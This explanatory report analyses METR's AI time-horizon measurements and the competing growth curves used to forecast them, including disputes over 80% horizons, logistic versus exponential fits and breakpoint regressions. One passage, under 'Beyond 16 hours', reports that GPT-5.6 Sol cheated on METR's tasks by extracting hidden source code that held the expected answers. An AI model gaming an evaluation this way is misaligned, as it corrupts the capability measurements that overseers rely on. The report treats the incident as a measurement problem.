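Other reasonable changes raise the estimates. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and got horizons 28–47% longer.

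The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the trend up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length could change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its fastest people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

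The kind of work measured can change the horizon far more than any of these adjustments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. If each range is represented by its geometric midpoint, METR's formula gives a slope of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of only 2.2 hours. In May, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. The two figures are for different AI models, and OpenAI estimated the task lengths, but the gap is still large. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real research often depends on knowledge of earlier work.

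### The dispute over 80% horizons

In February 2026, Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He fitted a Bayesian item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

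Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and an AI model succeeds on 98% of the easy ones, 80% of the average ones and 25% of the hard ones. Its success rate is 80% on a typical task but 68% on a random one, because easy tasks can raise the average much less than hard tasks can lower it. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is therefore shorter when defined by random tasks than when defined by typical ones. At a 50% success rate, the two definitions give the same length because the effects of easy and hard tasks cancel.

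Tasks of similar length vary a great deal in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always passed about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. That range includes GPT-5's 50% horizon.

Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR had published an estimate of about 15 minutes. Moss assumed that METR calculated the typical horizon, and he concluded that this measure greatly overstated what an AI model could do on a random task.

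METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the marginal definition. Their curve uses all attempts at tasks of a given length, so variation in difficulty already makes the slope shallower. Moss estimated a typical horizon of around 110 minutes and a marginal one of around 5 minutes for the newest AI model in his analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss accepted that he was wrong to describe METR's horizon as typical, but doubted that it was marginal, since METR never explicitly averages over difficulty.

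A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian model and agreed that the marginal definition was right. But his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. Moss had pooled these with the timed tasks, so errors in the estimates looked like variation in difficulty. The statistician recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times.

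One method in METR's March note checks this more directly by averaging success rates over tasks of similar length, as the marginal definition requires. For Opus 4.6, this gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian's model also averages over difficulty, and its success curves for the strongest AI models nearly match those of the simpler logistic model. Both results suggest that METR's 80% horizons are roughly right for a random task in its suite and that Moss's tenfold gap is much too large. METR thinks that correcting for noise in the task lengths would raise the horizons by perhaps 20%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 50%.

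### Beyond 16 hours

To find where an AI model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has very few left. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

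Five tasks are too few to distinguish between very long horizons. If each takes 24 hours and the slope is 0.6, an AI model with a 50-hour horizon should complete about 3.0 of the five on average, and one with a 200-hour horizon about 3.9. A fourfold difference in horizon changes the expected result by less than one task. The other 223 tasks help distinguish these horizons only through the assumed shape of the curve, which is why METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

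METR (2026) had a further problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the AI model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives METR's three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
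| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is nearly six years of full-time human work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, so it had to rely on other evidence to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading AI models.

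METR has since turned to harder tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with only five tasks, including a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is a broader update. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the time horizon chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but AI models did worse on work that required judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

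Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but their lengths are more uncertain because few people will spend weeks on a timed task for METR. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If weeks-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI models than day-long ones, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability.

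## Is capability growth exponential, faster than exponential or levelling off?

For a long-range forecast, errors in the level of time horizons matter less than errors in their growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons doubled every 218 days, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1. If every horizon were half as long, AI would reach it 0.6 years later. If horizons doubled half as fast, AI would reach it 4.8 years later. Both calculations assume a constant doubling time, which is true only of exponential growth.

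### METR's original exponential

The same paper introduced the time horizon and METR's first growth curve. It covered 12 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in April 2025, with one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon h against the release date t:

ln h = a + bt

The doubling time is ln 2 / b, which came to 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The exponential fit had an R² of at least 0.96, while a straight line through the raw horizons and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. Extending the exponential gave a central date of mid-2029 for the one-month horizon. The 2024 and 2025 data alone gave a date of about 2027, but they came from only seven AI models.

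Kwa and colleagues did not fit curves with more parameters, because they expected such curves to overfit 12 points. They also warned that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential. A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, has the formula

h = H / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where H is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the date of the inflection, when growth in hours per month is fastest. Long before m, the curve is almost exactly the exponential H × e^(k(t − m)). Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives 1 − h/H. At a tenth of its ceiling, the logistic is therefore only 10% below the exponential, and at the inflection, where h is half of H, it is 50% below.

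METR has since said that the intervals around its horizons often extend a factor of two in both directions. A logistic curve could therefore reach its inflection point before any single measurement fell clearly below the exponential. A run of low measurements would reveal the bend somewhat sooner, but Kwa and colleagues concluded that it is "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau without any sign of levelling off.

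Kwa and colleagues also gave a reason to expect faster than exponential growth. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do everything human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite 50% horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below 50%. If developers ever build such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. They added that an infinite horizon would not make the system arbitrarily capable.

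### Formulas for the rival curves

Most of the debate is about five curves. In the table, t is the time since a chosen starting date, and the other letters are parameters.

| Curve | ln h | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a + bt | Constant |
| Quadratic in the log | a + bt + ct² | Shortens steadily if c is positive |
| Power law | a + bt^c | Shortens if c is above 1, lengthens if c is below 1 |
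| Saturating | L + R / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Shortens until date m, then lengthens without limit |
| Diverging at a finite date | a − q × ln(T − t) | Shrinks to zero at date T |

The exponential is a special case of both the quadratic (c = 0) and the power law (c = 1). The saturating curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of the horizon, with a floor of L and a ceiling of L + R, whereas the logistic curve above is S-shaped in the horizon itself. The saturating curve's percentage growth rate can therefore rise for years before it falls, while the logistic's falls from the start.

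Steady progress could make a model's horizon infinite on a particular date. Suppose an AI model has a constant chance λ of making a fatal error in each hour of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length x is e^(−λx), so its 50% horizon is ln 2 / λ. If λ halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. If λ instead falls by 0.01 each month, starting from 0.07, the horizon is 10 hours at the start, 17 hours after three months, 69 hours after six and infinite after seven. This linear fall in λ produces the diverging curve with q = 1.

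In that example, λ improves steadily, and only the conversion to hours makes the growth explosive. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that claims such as "improving exponentially" need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Forecasters can still predict the horizon in hours, but a bend in the horizon's trend does not necessarily mean a bend in the underlying ability, especially since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty does not rise evenly with the logarithm of human time.

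### Four shapes that fit about equally well

Jonas Moss compared the first four curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He built each curve into the same Bayesian item response model that produced his 80% horizons. In this model, ability increases linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, so if ability grows linearly over time, the horizon grows exponentially.

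The four curves' ELPD-LOO scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them, but their forecasts differed widely. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has associated it with AI that can take over programmers' work.

| Curve | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
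|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic in the log | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never | |

The quadratic curve reaches the one-month threshold 10 months before the exponential, and the 125-year threshold 31 months before it. The second threshold is between ten and eleven doublings above the first. The exponential takes 46 months to get from one to the other, an average of about 4.4 months per doubling, and the quadratic takes 25 months, an average of about 2.4.

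Moss's month seems to be much longer than METR's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of just under five hours. At Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours, METR's working month, around September 2027. It would reach 720 hours, a month counted day and night, in mid-2028, which is much closer to his exponential date of September 2028. With METR's month, that date would be about nine months earlier. The definition of a month doesn't affect which curves fit, but it would distort any comparison between his dates and METR's.

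The choice of curve also shifts the forecast more than the tenfold disagreement over 80% horizons does. Defining the 80% horizon by random tasks instead of typical ones delays the date when the exponential reaches 125 years by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. Moss's summary says the effect is no more than about a year, but that is true only of the other two curves. Keeping typical tasks and switching from the exponential to the quadratic brings the date forward by 34 months, to February 2030.

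Moss warned that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human task times as exact. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about which curve is right. For three of the four curves, the 95% interval for the date of reaching a one-month horizon ends by May 2029, but the fourth, which fits about as well, almost never reaches that horizon.

The power law allows growth to be slower or faster than exponential, and an exponent above 1, meaning faster, fit the data better. This is some evidence against a gradual slowdown that began early in the series, but not against a plateau, because a power law cannot level off at a ceiling.

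Moss also tried a curve that diverges at a finite date. In this Bayesian analysis, the estimated date barely moved from the prior, the range of dates considered plausible before looking at the data. The data therefore contained almost no information about the date, and a forecast from this curve mostly reflects the dates assumed. This is unsurprising if the date is far away, because an exponential would then fit almost as well. Suppose horizons will diverge ten years after the end of a two-year series. The time remaining falls from twelve years to ten during the series, so the doubling time shortens by only a sixth, for example from 4.8 months to 4.0.

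A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss's main analysis started much later. He expected several of the curves to fit the earlier years badly, and guessed that the exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older AI models, the ELPD-LOO scores were even closer together, within about 3 points, and the longer series had a kink in 2024 that none of the smooth curves captured well. Moss doubted that such old data should influence a forecast. Extending the series therefore didn't show which curve fits best, and it raised the question of whether the trend changed abruptly.

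### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. They fitted the logistic curve to the horizons of 15 AI models that led the field when released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so growth had apparently begun to slow eight months before they published.

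They presented this as contradicting METR, which they said had fitted a sigmoid with an inflection point far in the future. The version of METR's paper that includes o3 gives no date for an inflection point and makes only the weaker claim that nobody can predict a plateau from the early part of the curve.

The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Horizons are measured in minutes, so the curves were typically off by about 5 and 18 minutes respectively. The gap is large, but Ge and colleagues said the comparison was unfair, and there are several reasons to agree.

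The errors are measured in minutes, not logarithms, so a low score mainly shows that the logistic passes close to the handful of AI models released in 2025. The logistic was also fitted to minimise squared error in minutes, the same measure used for the comparison, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimise squared error in logarithms. An exponential fitted in minutes would do at least as well as METR's on this measure, and probably much better.

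Another row of the same comparison shows that the scores can be misleading. One of Ge and colleagues' models multiplies an exponential by a factor that contains a second exponential. Setting the second one to zero gives a single exponential like METR's, so the model's best fit must be at least as good as METR's. Yet its reported error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because Ge and colleagues used likelihood to fit it to passes and failures on individual tasks, then scored it in minutes. The large error reflects this mismatch, not the shape of the curve.

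Finally, they scored every curve on the same points used to fit it, which they called unavoidable with so few AI models. The logistic also has three parameters, while the exponential has two. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Growth from several technologies at once

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth could look exponential for years and then stop. They treated capability as the product of two technologies, the base AI model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step:

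h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. The reasoning term is zero for AI models without reasoning training, which began with o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models had already begun to level off when reasoning became the main source of growth, and reasoning would soon level off too.

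This model's error in minutes was 204, better than METR's exponential but much worse than the single logistic. Its fitting and scoring are mismatched in the same way, so the case for it depends mainly on its explanation.

A theorem supports part of that explanation. It concerns the product of k equally steep sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced in time. The proof relies on each sigmoid being close to an exponential before its inflection and close to a constant afterwards. Before the first inflection, all k factors are growing, so the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. After each inflection, one fewer factor is growing, so the rate falls from k to k − 1, then to k − 2, and so on. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

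With three factors, for example, the growth rate would be 3, then 2, then 1, then roughly zero. The theorem describes growth that slows in stages, not a steady exponential that suddenly ends. METR's horizons instead grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that speed-up because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂r, has no effect until reasoning training begins, but the theorem covers only plain sigmoids. It shows that a product of saturating technologies eventually saturates, but it does not predict when.

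Ge and colleagues accepted that the forecast then depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and left that question to experts. Their hypothesis is hard to test in general, because an analyst can explain any continued growth by adding another sigmoid. It becomes testable once an analyst fixes the number of technologies and their inflection dates, as Ge and colleagues did in their fitted model.

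### What the 2026 measurements did to these curves

The single logistic predicts a specific ceiling, exactly twice its value at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons on METR's original tasks of 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025, 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August. A straight line between o3 and Grok 4 gives about 103 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The logistic typically misses by 5 minutes, which suggests that this estimate is not far off.

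Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last AI model in Ge and colleagues' sample. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, 40% above the curve's ceiling. The estimate would exceed the ceiling even if the curve's inflection point were as high as GPT-5's 137 minutes, which would put the ceiling at 4 hours 34 minutes. But this was one measurement with a very wide interval, whose upper end was above 20 hours, so it casts doubt on the ceiling but doesn't refute it.

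METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so it tested later AI models on a different set of tasks. The change raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours, the figure Lee gives. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval starting at 5 hours. Using only METR's private tasks, the estimate was 7 hours 11 minutes, about 60% above the raised ceiling. METR thought that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower horizons by about 30%, which would bring this estimate to about 5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which removed most of the remaining doubt that models had passed the ceiling.

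METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent AI models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The account is second-hand, but a working week of about 40 hours would be nearly nine times the adjusted ceiling, so a logistic curve with its inflection in June 2025 is no longer tenable.

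The component model does little better with its original numbers. Ge and colleagues' projection from it stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, which puts it at roughly four to five hours then, but METR had measured at least 16 hours some months before. In the fit, reasoning was at half its final value in June 2026 and base models were past half of theirs, so the curve could rise at most fourfold from there, to less than 20 hours. The general idea that several technologies level off at different times could still be right, but either reasoning had much further to go than the fit implied or something else was adding to growth.

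METR's original exponential was also far too low. It reached 167 hours in mid-2029 with a doubling every 207 days, which implies a horizon of about 2.6 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was more than four times as long, and the change of tasks explains only a small part of the gap. Growth in 2026 was consistent with an exponential, but a much steeper one than METR had fitted to the period since 2019.

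Some forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth failed as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a superexponential curve for the 80% horizon. A commenter on tdo's post read the curve as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes on the original tasks, about a ninth of the forecast.

An apparent plateau can also depend on the success rate chosen. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by 8%. In December 2025, the 80% horizon alone could reasonably have suggested that progress was levelling off. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes soon made that unlikely, although METR had by then changed both the tasks and the fitting method.

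Moss's curves are harder to tell apart. If horizons doubled every 4.3 months from Opus 4.5's, they would reach about 21 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A horizon of 40 hours is about twice that, which slightly favours the faster curves, but the difference is no larger than METR's usual measurement error. The saturating curve also remains possible. It almost never reaches a month, but its ceiling could still be well above 40 hours.

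All measurements so far are compatible with a later plateau. If the horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000 hours, or about one working year, then at 40 hours it would be only 2% below an exponential, a gap far too small for METR to detect. With an early doubling time of 3.6 months, the curve would reach its inflection point only 20 months later.

### Reasons to expect a bend

The measurements leave much open, so debate has turned to what drives growth and whether it will last. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues listed three influences. Training AI models to carry out long sequences of actions had probably sped up growth since 2024, but could be a one-off gain. The computing power used to train the most capable AI models had increased at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they expected limits on further increases to slow growth somewhat. Automating AI research would speed up growth,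 and they thought the effect would probably become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, which is roughly the level measured in November.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which an AI model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company can expand this training much faster than its total computing budget while the training uses a small share of that budget, but not once the share is large. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the rate reported in November, so no slowdown was visible by then.

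The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own index of benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

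Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

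A doubling of research speed could be the start of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose research speed doubled over the past year and each further doubling requires the same amount of progress. Research now goes twice as fast, so the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. These intervals add up to one year, so under these assumptions research becomes infinitely fast a year from now.

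This is the diverging curve again, and its date is as poorly determined as in Moss's analysis. METR's overall range for the increase in speed was a factor of 1.3 to 3. Under the same assumptions, a factor of 1.3 in a year puts the date more than three years away, and a factor of 3 puts it six months away. A single ratio also can't show whether research is still getting faster. If AI assistance doubled researchers' productivity once and then added no further gains, the horizon would continue on a steeper exponential.

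Other evidence suggests that the growth rate depends on the type of work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks that staff gave to AI may have changed. But Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the slower growth. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. If so, horizons could keep growing exponentially on METR's tasks but much more slowly on work that requires judgement, and no single curve would describe both.

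## How can a capability jump be told from a faster trend or from noise?

Most of the curves compared so far bend smoothly, and Jonas Moss found that none of his fitted the kink in METR's time horizons in 2024. A regression can allow for an abrupt change at a chosen date and estimate how much of the change was a one-off step and how much was a lasting rise in the growth rate.

### A step and a bend in one equation

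Let y be a capability score such as the ECI, t the date in years and τ the breakpoint. The regression is

y = a + bt + L × S + c × max(0, t − τ)

where S is 0 before τ and 1 from then on. The score rises by b points a year before the breakpoint and by b + c afterwards. L is the level shift and c is the slope change. If L is zero, the equation becomes the hinge used earlier for incident counts. If c is zero, the new trend runs parallel to the old one.

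Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, a new score arrives every two months, and scores typically lie 1.5 points from the trend. Then the index either jumps once by 4 points or, with no jump, starts growing twice as fast, at 30 points a year. For each case, the table gives the latest score's expected distance above the old trend and the standard errors of L and c, assuming an analyst knows the old trend exactly and estimates L and c together.

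| New scores | 4-point step | Doubled growth | Standard error of L | Standard error of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

After two new scores, the scenarios look alike, and the true change is only about 1.2 standard errors in either. After four, the slope change of 15 points a year is 3.7 standard errors, but the step is only 2.2. Eight scores are enough to identify both. In practice it takes longer because the old trend is uncertain too.

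A third possibility is that the first new score was too high. Later scores would then fall back to the old trend, but this would not appear on a chart of record scores. A score that is 4 points too high stays the record for about three months, until real progress catches up, so the chart shows a step followed by a plateau. Errors of this size are common. For example, Epoch AI's table gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

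AI Impacts, a research group, studied sudden progress in the history of technology and measured each jump in years of earlier progress. The size of a jump is the new score minus the score expected from the old trend, divided by that trend's yearly growth. If the trend was 15 points a year, a 4-point jump equals about three months of progress. This lets researchers compare jumps in different units, but it also makes a jump look larger if earlier progress was slow. On a trend of 8 points a year, the same 4-point jump equals six months.

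### Searching for the date of a break

Analysts rarely know the breakpoint in advance. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record ECI scores between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The two lines had a lower AIC than a single line (43.6 versus 48.8).

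With only 17 observations, the small-sample correction matters. AICc reduces that gap of 5.2 points to 1.6 when the size of the scatter is counted as a parameter, so the single line still has substantial support by Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb.

Searching for the best break date also makes a break look more significant than it is. If growth never changed, testing one date fixed in advance would still find a "significant" bend 5% of the time because of noise. Trying 5,000 dates and keeping the best raises that rate, but by far less than 5,000 independent tests would, because moving the break by a day hardly changes the fit. For evenly spaced observations, searching the middle 80% of the series raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to at most about 23%. By the same approximation, the p-value for the ECI break is about 4%, compared with 0.7% if the date had been fixed in advance.

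Epoch AI also drew 2,000 artificial data sets from the 17 scores, and the two-line model had the lower AIC in 90% of them, so the bend doesn't depend on one or two scores. But this test can't measure how often a straight trend would produce such a bend by chance, because every artificial data set comes from scores that already contain the bend. An analyst would have to simulate straight trends with realistic noise and repeat the whole search on each to estimate that.

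In the resampling, the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

### Did the break come before o1?

That interval ended before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 in December, although the usual explanation for the speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI ran a similar search on METR's time horizons and found a break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

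The April date may partly result from requiring the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden step in September, lines that must meet have to start climbing earlier to reach those models' scores. Refitting the 17 record scores with and without a step gives a rough test of this. The refit closely reproduces Epoch AI's slopes. The last two columns show how much worse each fit is than the best one.

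| Fit | Step | Points a year, before and after | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | None | 10.8 throughout | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Step at o1-preview | 6.0 | 9.1 throughout | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Bend on 8 April 2024 | None | 8.3, then 15.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Step and bend at o1-preview | 4.0 | 8.3, then 14.4 | 0 | 0 |

A model with a step and a bend at o1-preview fits as well as one with a bend in April, so the April date is not good evidence that growth sped up before reasoning models. The 4-point step would equal about six months of progress at the earlier rate, but its standard error is 2.7, so it could also be zero. The comparison is slightly biased towards o1-preview, because its date was chosen in hindsight and AIC doesn't penalise that choice.

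METR's time horizons support an earlier start. In the version on Epoch AI's page, GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 6.6 minutes in April 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 18.7 minutes in June, and o1-preview had 22.2 minutes in September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, so most of the gain on these tasks from April to September came before reasoning models arrived.

### Choosing a window is choosing a breakpoint

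METR's January 2026 table of horizons gives three doubling times: 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The three fits use overlapping data and differ only in their start dates, so they are not three separate measurements of an accelerating trend.

Fitting a line only to the data from 2024 onwards gives the same recent slope as fitting the whole series with a level shift and a slope change on 1 January 2024. An analyst who chooses a window therefore assumes a breakpoint, usually without testing it or counting it as a parameter. A steady acceleration with no break would also give shorter doubling times for later windows.

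Starting the window at the beginning of 2024 also favours a steep slope, because it begins at a low point near the end of a flat stretch and includes the whole recovery. GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo's was barely longer 13 months later. The record ECI rose by only 1.5 points over the same period, from 125.8 to 127.3.

The estimated speed-up varies with the method. The ratio of METR's longest doubling time to its shortest is 2.2, while the break Epoch AI found in the ECI gives 1.85 and the one it found in METR's horizons gives 1.4. All three show faster growth after some point in 2024, but they would give a forecaster quite different growth rates for 2027.

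### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration with the expanding-window backtests described earlier. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, an AI model has five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools.

The eight curves, from slowest to fastest growth, were:

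1. one straight line
2. separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
3. a straight line that could bend once, if BIC favoured a bend
4. a line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time
5. a quadratic
6. a power law
7. an exponential
8. a hyperbola that diverges at a finite date

Across the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the most accurate forecasts six months ahead. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast, so this fit includes both a level shift and a slope change. Unlike the segments on either side of a breakpoint in time, the two lines can continue side by side, so a non-reasoning model released in 2025 belongs to the slower line.

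On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of AI models from before reasoning training, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

The stability check described earlier prevents a precise conclusion about the growth rate. It leaves out one release at a time, and with 20 or fewer releases, a single trial is enough to meet the 5% threshold. Any curve that beats the overall winner in one trial therefore joins the set of best fits, and several accelerating curves did so on each of the three measures. The results support acceleration over a single straight line, but they don't distinguish a sudden break from smoothly accelerating growth.

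The backtests are also a weaker test of the break than the number of forecasts suggests. The first training window for the mathematics index ended in September 2024, the month of o1-preview's release, and the one for WeirdML ended in January 2025. Nearly all the forecasts for these two therefore show how well a curve adapts once reasoning models exist, not whether it could have predicted them. Five of the eight curves can only speed up, and none has a ceiling, so the study could not have found a gradual levelling off.

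Epoch AI says that "reasoning" is only a convenient label. Over the same few months, companies started using more computing power to produce answers and more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and these causes can't be separated in the data. The three measures that accelerated also come mostly from programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

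### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks, earlier Claude models lay close to a straight line and Mythos was clearly above it. Anthropic published the change in slope for different breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
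|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The estimated speed-up more than doubled when the breakpoint was moved less than three months later, because Mythos alone then determined the new slope. The regression could not distinguish a level shift from a slope change.

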